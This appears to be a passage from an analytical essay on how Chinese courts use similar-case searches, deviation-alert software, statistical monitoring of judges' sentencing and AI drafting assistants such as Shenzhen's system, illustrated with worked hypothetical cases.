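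Article 22 links the database to the evaluation of judges' work. In Wininger's translation, courts must base their judgments on database cases, and this counts when they evaluate the quality of a case. Read literally, that would contradict Article 21. In Finder's version, which is more plausible, courts should take a judge's use of database cases into account in the performance evaluation. The effect then largely depends on whether a court gives credit for searching properly, whatever the result, or only for following what the search found. Under the second method, a judge with good reasons to depart would still lose marks.

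The table sets the national duties side by side.

| Rule | Which courts | Trigger | What the judge consults | What the judge or panel must write | Who reads it | Do parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 opinions, search | All | Dispute over the law, or risk of inconsistent judgments | Similar and related cases | Search report | Panel or professional judges' meeting | No |
| 2018 opinions, rejected advice | All | Panel rejects the meeting's unanimous or majority view | The meeting's view | Reasons in the case-handling system | Division head and president | No |
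| 2020 Guiding Opinions, search | All | Unclear law, internal meeting, leader's order or other need | Earlier cases in ranked order | Part of the trial report, or a separate report | Panel and internal meetings | No |
| 2020 Guiding Opinions, response | All | Party or prosecutor submits a guiding case | That case | Whether the court referred to it, and why | Anyone who reads the judgment | Yes |
| 2021 Measures | Mainly the SPC | Nine situations | Guiding cases and SPC judgments | Part of the trial report, or a separate report | Panel and internal meetings | No |
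| 2024 procedures, search | All | Hearing a case | Case Database | The articles on searching and use set no separate report | – | – |
| 2024 procedures, response | All | Party or prosecutor relies on a database case | That case | Response in the judgment | Anyone who reads the judgment | Yes |

### One contract dispute, decided both ways

Suppose a shop orders shelving for 400,000 yuan. The contract sets a penalty of 1% of the price for each day of delay, and the supplier delivers 60 days late. The shop claims the full penalty of 240,000 yuan but can prove a loss of only 50,000. The supplier asks the court to reduce the penalty, which Chinese law allows when the penalty is far above the loss.

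A panel of three judges at a primary court hears the case. The judge in charge finds one reference case in the Case Database and two recent judgments of the intermediate court above it. In all three, the court cut the penalty to the proven loss plus 30%. In this case, that would be 65,000 yuan.

If the panel agrees on 65,000, it has little more to do. The judge in charge lists the three cases in the trial report and mentions them when the panel deliberates. If the supplier's lawyer relied on the database case, the panel must respond to it in the judgment, though a sentence or two may be enough. If neither side raised the case, the judgment need not mention it, and the shop may never learn that it influenced the result.

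Now suppose the supplier delayed on purpose to sell the first batch of shelving to a customer who paid more. The panel thinks 65,000 yuan lets the supplier off too lightly and wants to award 120,000.

The panel could conclude that the earlier cases are not similar, because none of them involved a deliberate delay. The judge in charge makes that comparison, and if the conclusion stands, the panel has no departure to explain. But the division head might disagree. According to Yuan, a panel that distinguishes its case from a guiding case must have the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee check the distinction. Yuan says these bodies are generally very cautious about backing a panel that wants to distinguish a guiding case or an SPC case.

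If the panel accepts that the cases are similar, its award may change the intermediate court's standard, so under the 2018 opinions the case goes to the professional judges' meeting. If most of the judges there prefer 65,000, the panel can still keep its award of 120,000, but it must enter its reasons in the system and notify the division head and the president. They may send the case to the adjudication committee. If the committee chooses 65,000, the panel must issue a judgment for that amount.

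Both awards could be lawful, but awarding 65,000 takes a few lines in a report, while the other award may take two meetings and a written defence. For a judge with hundreds of cases a year, that difference alone is a reason to choose 65,000. The written defence does have some value to the judge if someone later complains, because reasons recorded before the judgment are better evidence of honest disagreement than an explanation written afterwards.

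### What the software puts on the screen

Whether the panel counts as departing from similar cases depends on which cases it has seen. Under Article 12 of the 2020 Guiding Opinions, courts are to improve the software that "pushes" similar cases to judges, and the SPC repeated this aim in Article 8 of its 2022 Opinions on AI. Shanghai's courts had such a system by 2017, and Liaoning and Inner Mongolia later adopted their own.

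A program that pushes cases to judges can influence a result without predicting it. In the shelving dispute, it might match cases by the category "sale contract" and the word "penalty", and list the three judgments that point to 65,000 yuan first. A judgment from a neighbouring county that awarded more because of a deliberate delay might be on the fourth page. The judge could stop before reaching it, since the 2020 rule does not require further searching once a similar case is found at a higher level. The panel would then believe that it was alone in wanting to award more.

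The search report gives colleagues some chance to notice this, because they can repeat the search with the same database and method. But they would probably get the same ranking, and the report cannot list a case the judge never saw.

In 2024, Xiao Kai and two colleagues from a district court in Shanghai identified problems with similar-case search systems in their infrastructure, information processing, control of algorithms and the use of their results in judgments. They proposed building the systems around the Case Database and matching cases by a map of their legally relevant elements, which might distinguish cases involving deliberate delays from those involving accidental ones.

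Ranking has less influence in the Case Database because it holds far fewer cases. It held 4,338 edited cases when Finder wrote in December 2024, and 5,216 reference cases a year later. When Finder searched its full text for "sexual harassment", she got three results. But the SPC has more influence over what a judge finds there. Article 4 of the database procedures generally allows no more than two reference cases on the same specific legal question. A judge may therefore find a single approved answer, whereas a search of millions of judgments may support several outcomes. This makes the search more like consulting a recommendation, although people at the SPC choose the answer.

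### How judges and interns search

The judge in charge is legally responsible for the search, but someone else often does it. According to Yuan, who interned at a district court in Shenzhen and the Shanghai Financial Court, the judge leaves it to an assistant, and an assistant who has a law student to help usually has the student search first. An intern may therefore choose the keywords.

Yuan tried the Shanghai push system only a few times. It often showed too few similar cases or inaccurate matches, and it ran only on certain computers on the court's internal network. The SPC's public website of judgments had become unreliable, so Yuan turned to commercial databases. Nobody much cared which database a case came from. This is one person's experience up to May 2022, and the software may well have improved since.

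According to Yuan, the resulting reports often just list the full text, a summary or an excerpt of each case, usually with no analysis of how it applies to the pending one. A reader who has not spoken to the report's author can hardly see the connection. The report goes into an auxiliary file, which accompanies the case on appeal or retrial. The judges there can read it, but the parties cannot.

Finder asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges in major cities about the Case Database. All of them said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped with similar cases. Several thought it had too few cases in any one area for a proper comparison. One complained that the accounts were too abstract and left out too many facts, and that the original judgments were hard to find without party names and case numbers. These omissions are a serious problem for a judge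 who wants to depart from a reference case. To show that the shelving dispute is different, for example, the panel has to know whether the supplier in the reference case also delayed on purpose, and an editor may have removed that fact.

Some judges also disregard guiding cases despite the duty to refer to them. Lu Xingfu, a law professor, observed in 2022 that some judges follow guiding cases, while others distinguish, ignore or depart from them. Those who depart may invoke the public interest, stretch the meaning of the guiding case, or argue that China is not a case-law country. Lu proposed letting parties appeal directly to the SPC if they believe a court has departed from a guiding case.

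The SPC had published 224 guiding cases by the time of Guo and Sun's (2024) *最高人民法院指导性案例2023年度司法应用报告*, which studied 11,286 cases that applied them. That is very few compared with the tens of millions of cases that Chinese courts accept each year. The count probably misses judges who followed a guiding case without citing it, but it suggests that courts rarely explain publicly whether and why they followed one. Yuan's explanation is that parties seldom cite useful cases, so courts seldom have to respond to them.

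### Precedent or quality control?

*HOW “CASE LAW” WORKS IN THE CHINESE COURTS*, by the legal scholar Donald Clarke and Yuan, sets out their exchange, in which Clarke responded on his blog to Yuan's account. Clarke thought the searches looked like the work of "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction". Where courts respect precedent, a past decision is itself a reason to decide a similar case the same way now. The Chinese preference for cases from the past three years suggested to him that the concern was instead to avoid contradictory results at the same time. Inconsistency with older cases matters less for that purpose.

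Clarke also wondered why court staff did so much of the searching when the parties' lawyers could do it at their clients' expense. He concluded that the courts did not welcome the lawyers' help.

Yuan agreed that internal consistency was arguably the SPC's main motive, but gave other reasons for the lawyers' absence. Many lawyers had never learned to work with cases at law school, and Chinese judges control proceedings so firmly that they often ignore lawyers' research. The last point partly supports Clarke.

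The three-year preference is weaker evidence than Clarke suggests, because it does not apply to guiding cases and because recent judgments are more likely to reflect current statutes. His point about lawyers is somewhat weaker since 2024, because a party can now demand a written response to any case in the database.

The Chinese legal scholar Gu Peidong accepts much of what Clarke describes and sees value in it. In *效力抑或效用* (2022), Gu argues that Chinese courts should value earlier cases for their overall usefulness, not only for their binding force. One use he lists is making trial supervision and management more effective. The 2018 procedure for rejecting a meeting's advice directly serves that use. In the shelving dispute, the panel would write its reasons for the division head and the president, who can send the case to the adjudication committee. The shop and the supplier would have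 no right to read those reasons.

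## How does court software detect a departure, and what must the judge do next?

A judge's duties after a deviation alert depend on the court and its software. Shanghai's high court ordered one check that lets the judge ignore a warning and continue. Researchers describe other systems that send the draft to the division head or block it. The SPC supported such alerts in its 2022 Opinions but left these details open.

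### From the case file to the warning

Suppose a man steals from a shop and the judge drafts a sentence of eight months. The software first has to turn the case file into data. Shanghai's high court described this step in *上海“数字法院”（二期）*, its procurement specification for the second phase of the city's "digital court". The program reads scanned papers, extracts facts that the court has defined in advance, and stores each with the passage it came from. The court asked for more than 1,000 such facts across 14 categories of case, and judges can correct what the program extracts. In the theft case, the facts might include the value of the goods, any earlier convictions and whether the man gave himself up.

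The software then works out what result to expect, either by finding earlier cases with similar facts or by predicting a sentence with a statistical model. According to Shuai Yinan's 2020 study of what such systems can and cannot do, *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, the developers of an older Shanghai system, the "206 system", trained a sentencing model on 300,000 theft cases from across the country.

If the software finds five similar theft cases with sentences of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 months, the average is 12 months. The draft sentence of eight months is 33% below that. If the court has set the threshold at 25%, any draft below nine months or above 15 triggers an alert, including this one.

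The program sends the warning to the judge, a supervisor or both. It may record whether the judge changed the draft, ignored the warning or gave a reason. If the warning doesn't go to the division head first, the judge can quietly correct a typing error.

### Where to set the threshold

A percentage threshold doesn't account for how much the earlier sentences vary. Sentences of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months also average 12, so a draft of eight months is again 33% below the average and triggers an alert, even though one of the five earlier judges imposed that sentence.

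A court can allow for this by measuring the gap in standard deviations, which show how far sentences typically lie from their average. The standard deviation is about 1.6 months for the first five sentences and 6.3 months for the second five. The draft is therefore 2.5 standard deviations below the first average but only 0.6 below the second.

A third method counts cases. Citing a press interview with He Fan, an official in the SPC's judicial reform office, Shuai describes a system that warns the judge when a result clearly differs from those in 85% of similar judgments by the same court and higher courts. The 85% is a share of cases, and Shuai does not report how large a difference must be to count as clear. In the table, a difference of two months is assumed to be enough.

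| Test for a draft of 8 months | Earlier sentences: 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | Earlier sentences: 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% from the average | Alert (33%) | Alert (33%) |
| More than 2 standard deviations from the average | Alert (2.5) | No alert (0.6) |
| Clearly different from at least 85% of cases | Alert (100%) | No alert (80%) |

Real sentences can vary as widely as those in the last column. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, a study of judges' sentencing discretion, Wu Yuhao (2021) cites a model by the legal scholar Bai Jianjun. For a driver who killed one person, bore full responsibility and fled the scene, the model predicted 1,036 days in prison. Some courts imposed far less, such as 510 days, and others far more, such as 1,530. Both sentences differ from the prediction by about half, so a 25% threshold would flag them.

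Wu treats the threshold as a policy choice, and no statistical rule can settle which one is right. A court sets it low if it wants to narrow judges' discretion and high if it trusts them.

### How false alerts arise

Suppose the thief's sister scolded him until he ran to the police station, and the judge counted this as voluntary surrender, which can reduce a sentence. A program easily recognises the phrase "gave himself up voluntarily", but may not match the story about the sister to the same category. Shuai makes this point with a similar example.

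If the program misses the surrender, it compares the man with thieves who never surrendered. If it had compared him with thieves who did, their sentences might have been 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10 months, an average of 8.4 months. The draft sentence would then be only 5% below the average, and the judge would get no alert.

The same error can also hide a judge's mistake. If the judge also overlooks the surrender and drafts a 12-month sentence, the draft matches the software's average, so nobody receives a warning and the man gets too long a sentence.

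A poor choice of comparison cases has similar effects. Suppose the sentences of 12, 13 and 14 months were for thefts from homes, which the court treats as more serious than theft from a shop. Without them, the average falls to 10.5 months and the draft is 24% below it, just inside the threshold. But the two remaining cases are a weak basis for an average, and adding one more could trigger the alert again.

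Shuai describes a real dispute like this. Before the SPC gave clear guidance on stealing virtual property online, some courts treated it as theft and others as illegally obtaining computer data. The software chose similar cases largely by the charge in the indictment, so if prosecutors charged theft, the judge saw no cases from courts that had chosen the computer offence. An alert that relied on the same search would have made a judge who preferred the computer offence look isolated, even though courts were divided.

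Even an accurate alert does not explain why the judge's sentence differs from the prediction. These alerts compare only the final sentence with the prediction, as Wang Yijue (2025) points out in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on sentencing with AI. The judge may have given more credit for the surrender, thought the theft less serious, or typed the wrong number. Someone has to ask the judge to find out which, so an alert can easily lead to a request for reasons even if no rule requires them.

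Wang Yijue also warns that software can make sentences more uniform while moving them further from what they should be. After the 2011 riots in England, courts imposed heavier sentences to deter others. A model trained on those cases would treat the heavier sentences as normal, and a judge who returned to ordinary sentencing would seem lenient.

### Judging the judge instead of the judgment

Wu proposed looking for judges whose sentences are consistently unusual rather than for individual unusual sentences. The facts of a case may justify one odd sentence, but a judge who is four months too lenient in case after case probably has a different approach to sentencing.

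Wu collected published judgments from Beijing's primary courts for 2014 to 2020. They covered 47,655 prison sentences for theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and causing serious traffic accidents. Wu counted each defendant separately and linked each sentence to one of 340 judges, using the presiding judge if a panel had decided the case.

The first step was to measure how much of the variation in sentences comes from differences between judges. Wu split the variance, a measure of spread, into a part between judges and a part between cases decided by the same judge:

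judge's share = variance between judges ÷ (variance between judges + variance within judges' cases)

The share was 7.8% for theft (18.08 ÷ (18.08 + 214.20)), 5.3% for traffic accidents, 6.1% for fraud, 7.0% for robbery and 11.3% for intentional injury. Wu suggests that judges have more discretion in injury cases because these often involve quarrels, provocation and other circumstances that are hard to weigh.

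These percentages are shares of the variation in sentences, not of the sentence itself. The square root of the variance between judges is a better guide to the difference in months. By that measure, a judge typically differs from the average by 4.3 months for theft and 4.8 for injury. Wu argues that with a difference of 10%, a defendant facing about three years could get roughly four months more or less depending on the judge. That estimate is about right, although the calculation wrongly applies the 10% to the length of the sentence.

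The judge's share may also be too high. Wu describes adjusting for the facts of each case only in the second step, so the first may attribute to judges some differences that come from their cases. Courts mostly assign cases at random, which helps make judges' cases similar within a court but not across different districts of Beijing.

In the second step, Wu estimated each judge's own effect with a regression, which separates the influence of several factors on a result:

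sentence in months = starting level + effects of the facts + effect of the judge

An effect of 3 means that the judge's sentences average three months longer than those of judges as a group, after the model accounts for the facts. Wu then converted the effects into standard deviations to compare judges across crimes.

The method flagged 22% to 28% of judges for each crime with a threshold of one standard deviation, and 6% to 9% with a threshold of two. At the lower threshold, 73 of the 340 judges were flagged for at least two crimes. Seven were unusually harsh for three or more crimes, and three were unusually lenient. Wu thinks these judges most need attention, because a pattern across several crimes suggests a general attitude to punishment.

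The method can produce false alerts. It records the value of stolen goods in only three broad bands, so a judge who gets the bigger thefts within a band will look harsh. Its list of factors also omits the court and the year. Judges in the robbery data had only about 11 cases each, so a few unusual ones could get a judge flagged. A threshold in standard deviations will also flag outliers in almost any group, even if all the judges' sentences differ by only a few days.

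Wu also acknowledges that the judge may not have chosen the sentence alone. Other panel members, court leaders or the adjudication committee may have influenced it. A judge could end up on the list for sentences the committee imposed.

Some judges on the list would have stayed within the sentencing guidelines, which allow an increase of 10% to 40% for repeat offenders. In Wu's example, most judges come to prefer about 10% as crime falls, while one continues to add 40%. Wu would correct that judge, although the guidelines permit the increase. This goes further than enforcing the law, since it limits judges to what other judges usually do.

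Wu wrote a program that lists judges whose sentencing may need correction, but doesn't report that any court uses it. As safeguards, Wu proposed that courts publish the method, tell judges that software is monitoring them and let them object. Wu also proposed that supervisors interview a judge before drawing conclusions and never rely on the score alone.

### What Shanghai ordered

Shanghai has been building its digital court since 2023. The first phase focused on supervision, using small programs that flagged defects in cases. For the second, the high court wanted software that would also help judges while they work on a case. Its specification for this software cites a Communist Party document from February 2025 and gives the supplier 12 months to finish. The specification is good evidence of what the court wanted, but weaker evidence of what judges now see on their screens.

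The court ordered 95 models to make the application of the law more uniform. Many of them check fixed rules, such as one that flags criminal judgments that leave out a fine and another that checks the length of a prison term. Others cover matters within judges' discretion, such as damages for patent infringement, fines for fraud and suspended sentences for intentional injury. A missing fine is probably a mistake, whereas an unusually low award of damages may be deliberate. Yet the court used almost the same words to describe how to build both kinds of model, and gave no threshold for either.

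In similar-case search, the software scores each earlier case for similarity and does not automatically send the judge any that score below 70. A judge who wants to find one of those cases has to search for it separately. This cutoff is not a threshold for detecting departures.

A sentencing tool covers dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police officers. It starts automatically after the trial hearing, or whenever the judge asks for it. The tool calculates a basic sentence, adjusts it for facts such as surrender or earlier convictions, proposes a range and compares its result with the prosecutor's recommendation. The judge can change the facts, for example to add a surrender the tool missed, and see the new range. The tool gives its advice before judgment, and its description mentions nothing that would stop a judge from choosing a sentence outside the range.

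The clearest account of what happens after an alert describes a check on the wording of documents. Before delivering a finished document to the parties, the software checks it for problems. If it finds one, it holds the document and suggests a correction. The judge can make the correction, or ignore the warning and send the document as it is. If the judge does nothing for 24 hours, the software sends it anyway. It also sends the document if the check has produced no result within two hours. This procedure never requires the judge to give a reason.

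We can learn little about unusual outcomes from that procedure, because standard wording is much less sensitive than the length of a criminal sentence. It does show that a court can build a pause into its software without giving a supervisor the final decision.

The high court uses stronger measures elsewhere. One program looks for lawyers who once worked at the court and may be barred from taking the case. Its most serious warning stops the court from assigning the case and immediately notifies supervisory staff.

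The software may still record a prompt that a judge ignores. The court wanted an AI assistant that can tell judges how many prompts they have not answered and give them a link to deal with them. It did not specify what an answer must contain, so a single click might be enough. A separate screen lists the prompts each case has received. For warnings about wasteful repeat proceedings, such as withdrawing a lawsuit and filing it again, the screen also shows the names of the presiding judge and the judge in charge.

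Another tool guides judges through the legal points in a case. Judges who disagree with it can click a thumbs-down button and choose a reason, such as an inaccurate result or reasoning that is too vague. They can also add comments and a screenshot. This feedback is voluntary, and its purpose is to help engineers improve the software rather than to justify the judge's decision.

### When the judge stands by the draft

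In the system that He Fan described, if a judge keeps the result after a warning, the software automatically sends the judgment to the division head for discussion. Shuai also cites stricter arrangements described by Wang Lusheng, a legal scholar who wrote in 2019 about the risks of judicial AI. Under these, a case that exceeded the threshold either could not enter the next stage or went straight to the division head for discussion in the adjudication committee. Shuai considers this interference with the judge before the decision. The study does not name the courts involved, and both descriptions date from before the 2022 Opinions.

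Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, gives a more recent account in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a blog article from March 2026. He writes that alerts appear when a draft differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and that some platforms automatically propose corrections. Judges then "must justify deviations to court leadership before proceeding". Luo thinks this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. He also quotes a provincial high court describing a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

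If the account is accurate, these judges have a duty to explain departures, since a draft that matches the expected result needs no justification.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the warning comes | Who receives the warning or case | Does it stop the next step? | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Fan's description, in Shuai | When the judge has reached a result | Judge, then division head | Not stated | Change the result or have the head discuss it |
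| Wang Lusheng's description, in Shuai | Before the case moves on | Division head, in some cases | Yes, in some cases | Change the result or go through internal discussion |
| Shanghai, sentencing tool | After the hearing, before judgment | Judge | No block described | Nothing further |
| Shanghai, wording check | After drafting, before delivery | Judge | For up to 24 hours | Correct, ignore or wait |
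| Wu's proposal | After judgment, across many cases | Supervisor | No | Take part in an interview |
| Luo's account | At the draft stage | Judge; court leaders hear the reasons | Yes, until the judge has justified the draft | Justify the departure |

Luo bases his findings on "fieldwork and document analysis", but he does not report how many judges he interviewed, or which courts he visited for this point and when. He also does not identify a rule, threshold or platform that requires judges to justify deviations. He states no geographical limit for this duty, but it is hard to read as a national rule because the SPC's 2022 Opinions do not contain it, and Shanghai's wording check lets judges ignore a warning without giving a reason. Luo is probably describing a practice in some courts. He may also be describing an alert combined with court leaders' older power to demand a report when a judgment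 might conflict with similar cases.

Luo's account is nonetheless the most direct evidence that an alert can force a judge to explain a disagreement with the software. It supports only part of the claim in Chen's 2022 newspaper article, because Luo does not write that judges must consult AI on every case or that their explanation must be in writing. More details about the courts he studied would help show how common the practice is.

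Some Chinese scholars want to limit what judges must do after an alert. Wang Yijue argues that courts should not attach too many conditions to departing from a predicted sentence. Shuai would let software freeze a case that has passed a fixed deadline, but the software could only advise on matters within the judge's discretion. A judge who kept a result after a warning would face no adverse consequences unless a formal procedure later reopened the case.

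Shuai also wants judges to give their own reasons for a decision, beyond what the software suggested. Under that rule, a judge who raised the thief's sentence from eight months to 12 months after an alert would have to justify the 12-month sentence.

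## What do AI drafting assistants write, and what is left to the judge?

Drafting assistants can write much of a Chinese judgment, including the reasons. Shenzhen's courts have had such a system since June 2024. The judge must settle the facts, the law and the outcome before the software writes the reasons. The judge then edits and signs the text. Neither the SPC's 2022 Opinions nor Shenzhen's guidelines require a judge to explain changes to a draft. But changes take time, and the average Shenzhen judge closed 744 cases in 2025.

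### From the case file to the judgment

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and assigned 11 judges to it full time. The legal scholar Liu Zhuang, interviewed in Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), says these judges acted like product managers, making sure the software did what judges needed. The system runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write new text. The developers further trained a leading Chinese model on statutes, judicial interpretations, judgments and legal scholarship.

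They also divided a judge's work into 85 procedures and examined which ones software could help with, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026), a report on the white paper the court released that September. The system now covers more than 90% of civil, administrative and criminal case types.

Suppose a woman sues a friend to recover a loan of 200,000 yuan. The friend produces a bank record showing that he transferred 80,000 yuan to her, and says this repaid part of the loan. She says it repaid an earlier one. The software reads the file, lists the payments and identifies the dispute over what the 80,000 yuan was for. It suggests questions for the hearing and finds the relevant law. After the hearing, the judge believes the woman and decides that the friend owes the full 200,000 yuan. The software writes the reasons for that result only after the judge has decided.

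The table shows where the judge is involved. It combines the newspaper's account, Liu's interview and a briefing on Shenzhen by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*.

| Stage | What the software does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Checks the claim against the conditions for filing | Approves the result or changes it |
| Reading the file | Extracts parties, dates, amounts and evidence, and indexes the documents | Checks, corrects and adds |
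| Preparing the hearing | Lists disputed points, suggests questions and supplies legal rules | Chooses what to use |
| Decision | Flags doubtful points for the judge to resolve | Decides the facts, the law and the outcome |
| Drafting | Writes the text from the judge's decision | Revises and approves |

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2024) describe the last two stages as a sequence in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. They expect this pattern to last no matter how good the models become, because judges remain accountable for the result.

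Shenzhen's software starts its draft from the judge's own outcome, whereas a deviation alert shows the judge a different one. In the loan case, the judge therefore has no machine verdict to reject, but may still disagree with the draft's list of disputed points or its reasons.

### What the judge must decide first

Shenzhen's most detailed rules on this are in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, guidelines for using AI agents in courts. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a task in several steps. The Shenzhen court issued the guidelines in May 2026 with a local research institute and two universities. They are meant for judges and developers and are not binding law.

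Under the guidelines, the judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what happened, which law applies and who wins. Developers must prevent the software from offering "judgment suggestions" or producing a conclusion with one click. If a judge just enters a command to generate the judgment, the software should block the request or return the judge to the missing steps. An agent that works in stages must stop for human confirmation at every key decision.

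These limits are tighter than those in the 2022 Opinions, which support tools that assist with rulings. Shanghai's planned sentencing tool proposes a range of sentences, which would be hard to reconcile with Shenzhen's ban on judgment suggestions.

The guidelines are also meant to prevent a risk they describe, that a judge who overestimates the software or finds it convenient might let it weigh the evidence as well as do the typing. The authors warn that this could leave the judge with little real role and create a chain of automated decisions. Requiring judges to confirm each step does little to prevent this if they are in a hurry and confirm without reading.

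The rule about order also has a gap, because it requires a decision before the software writes the reasons, but by then the judge has already seen the software's summary, disputed points and choice of law. The Legislative Council Secretariat notes that developers also built some set rules for deciding cases into the hearing module. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), an article on criminal cases, recommends that judges form an initial opinion before they consult AI. In the loan case, the judge would then read the bank record and the messages before seeing the software's list.

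### What the 744 cases do and don't show

Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025, an average of 744 per judge. That average was 249 (50%) higher than in 2024 and 261 higher than the average for Guangdong, the surrounding province, as Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

A comparison of two years cannot show how much of the increase came from the software rather than from other changes, although the headline of that article credits AI. In the white paper, the court also credits better trial management, more specialised handling of cases and efforts to motivate staff. The number of cases judges close also depends on how many are filed, and courts across China accepted 10.8% more cases in 2025.

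Part of the increase may come from a fall in the number of judges. Dividing 773,828 by the average of 744 gives about 1,040 judges in 2025, while Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reported 1,173 in late 2024. If the court counted judges the same way both times, it had 11% fewer in 2025, which alone would raise the average by 13%.

The results for the system's first three months support the same conclusion. From July to September 2024, the courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier. But *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (China Daily, 2025) reports that the monthly average per judge rose from 33 to 49, or 48.5%. Both figures can be true if fewer judges were handling these cases, or if the court counted cases differently for each figure. The increase also came when, according to Liu, many judges were still reluctant to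 use the system.

The 2024 baseline is uncertain. The white paper's figures work out to 495 closed cases per judge that year, while Newsgd reports nearly 600 cases per judge. The higher number may include cases that the courts had accepted but not yet closed.

Much of the growth probably had nothing to do with Shenzhen's software, because the average for Guangdong province also nearly doubled, from 246.2 in 2017 to 483 in 2025. The comparison is rough, since the provincial average includes Shenzhen's own judges, who pull it up, and courts may have changed how they count cases.

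It is harder to tell whether judgments improved. The court reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the share of cases changed or sent back on appeal fell by 65%. These results are encouraging, but the newspaper gives no starting rates, and the same management reforms could have contributed. A shift towards simpler cases or more settlements would also reduce appeals. The intermediate court, which hears appeals from the city's district courts, uses the same software, so if the software misses a document at both levels, the appeal judges may uphold the mistake.

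### Plans to spread the system

The SPC has set up a base in Shenzhen for developing court AI and has added the system's functions to the national one-network platform. In September 2026, 23 intermediate and primary courts in 11 provinces were trying them out, according to *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), from the Shenzhen news programme Diyi Xianchang. The plan is to expand the trial gradually to the whole country. Zheng reports that courts in dozens more cities will receive the system.

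Liu expects this to be expensive. He questions whether some courts in central and western China need so much computing power, because they have lighter caseloads and have digitised less of their files. He also expects judges elsewhere to need persuading. In Shenzhen, most of the reluctant judges changed their minds once they had tried the system, but some who handle small-loan cases remained uninterested because those cases need little reasoning. One judge found the software least useful in the simplest and the most complex cases. Some judges who hear company disputes disagreed, and were already using it to write reasons in complicated cases.

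Shenzhen's guidelines do not automatically apply to courts that receive the software. Until the SPC finishes its own rules on AI-assisted adjudication, those courts have only the broader limits of the 2022 Opinions.

### Hainan, Suzhou and the SPC's own model

Other courts had drafting systems before or alongside Shenzhen. In Hainan, an island province, the high court's software extracts key facts from a case and helps to write the judgment, drawing on earlier rulings. The University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas (2025), an online guide to AI in criminal justice, reports large savings there:

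- judges produce judgments in over 50% less time;
- writing the judgment takes 70% less time;
- drafting procedural documents takes up to 90% less time.

The first figure presumably covers more of the work than the second, but the atlas doesn't define either. It also gives no dates, no method of measurement and no record of how long the work took before the software. A 90% saving on a ten-minute form is nine minutes, so without the earlier times nobody can work out how much of a Hainan judge's week the software saves.

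Suzhou's intermediate court, near Shanghai, tested generative AI in 2023 on loan, labour and housing lease disputes. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* cites a claimed accuracy of 70%. That could mean 70% of drafts were usable or judges kept 70% of the text. These would leave judges with very different amounts of work.

In November 2024 the SPC introduced its own model, the Faxin Legal Foundation model (法信法律基座大模型). Daniel Sprick's 2026 analysis, *AI for China's Courts*, identifies four official sources for the model's training data: nearly 160 million published judgments, the Case Database, a legal reference library and an internal website where court staff get answers to legal questions. A laboratory at Tsinghua University developed the model with Modelbest, a company with roots in the university, and a division of the SPC's publishing house manages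 the project.

Yicai reports that the Shenzhen court built its first version on a leading Chinese model, while the Oxford atlas says the court built it on the SPC's model, Faxin. Yicai's account is more plausible because Shenzhen launched that version five months before the SPC introduced Faxin. The court has since changed its underlying models.

Sprick could not establish how the SPC tested Faxin. The nearest evidence comes from LawBench, a Chinese test of how well legal AI remembers, understands and applies the law. Models did very well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right article of a statute or applying it accurately. Faxin's LawBench results are not public.

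Liu is more confident about Shenzhen. The system there looks up authoritative legal texts before it writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. He considers the risk of invented law very low. He and Sprick could both be right, since a program can quote a real article and still apply it to the wrong facts. In the loan case, it might correctly cite the rule on repaying loans but apply it to the 80,000 yuan, which belonged to a different loan.

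A drafting assistant has to handle cases as well as statutes, given the rules on guiding cases and the Case Database. Those rules make it too strong to say, as Liu does, that retrieval is easier in China because earlier cases cannot appear in a judgment's reasons.

More broadly, Sprick sees the Faxin model as a way to strengthen political control over courts. Its marketing promises a "correct political orientation", and Chinese standards require developers to test AI for compliance with official values. This is good evidence of what the developers were supposed to achieve, but it doesn't show how often politics would affect a draft. Politics may have little bearing on an ordinary loan dispute.

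Sprick also cites an official report that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI in 2023. Suzhou received approval for its system only that November, so the figure probably includes older programs that fill in templates. A court could also count toward the 98% if only a handful of its judges used the software.

### How a draft becomes the default

A default is whatever happens if nobody changes it. Once a drafting assistant has produced a judgment, the default is to issue that text.

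Suppose the judge in the loan case believed the woman because her testimony was convincing. The software, working from the file, writes that the date of the transfer fits the earlier loan better. The outcome is correct and the paragraph reads well, but it doesn't give the judge's reason. To fix it, the judge would have to replace the paragraph with an explanation of what made the testimony convincing, which is harder to put into words than a date. If the judge signs the draft as it is, which is much easier, and the friend appeals, the higher court will review a reason that the trial judge never relied on.

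A shortage of time is enough to cause this, even if no supervisor objects and the judge doesn't trust the software very much. Newsgd reports that the system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes, but it is unclear whether that includes the judge's review. If it does, the judge has little time to read carefully; otherwise, the real time saving is smaller.

A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about four hours per case with 495 cases, and about two hours and 40 minutes with 744. In that time the judge has to read the file, hold any hearing and reach a decision. At the higher caseload, an hour spent rewriting the reasons would use more than a third of the time available. Many cases settle or need only a short order, which leaves more time for the others, but a judge who rewrote every draft would soon fall behind colleagues who didn't.

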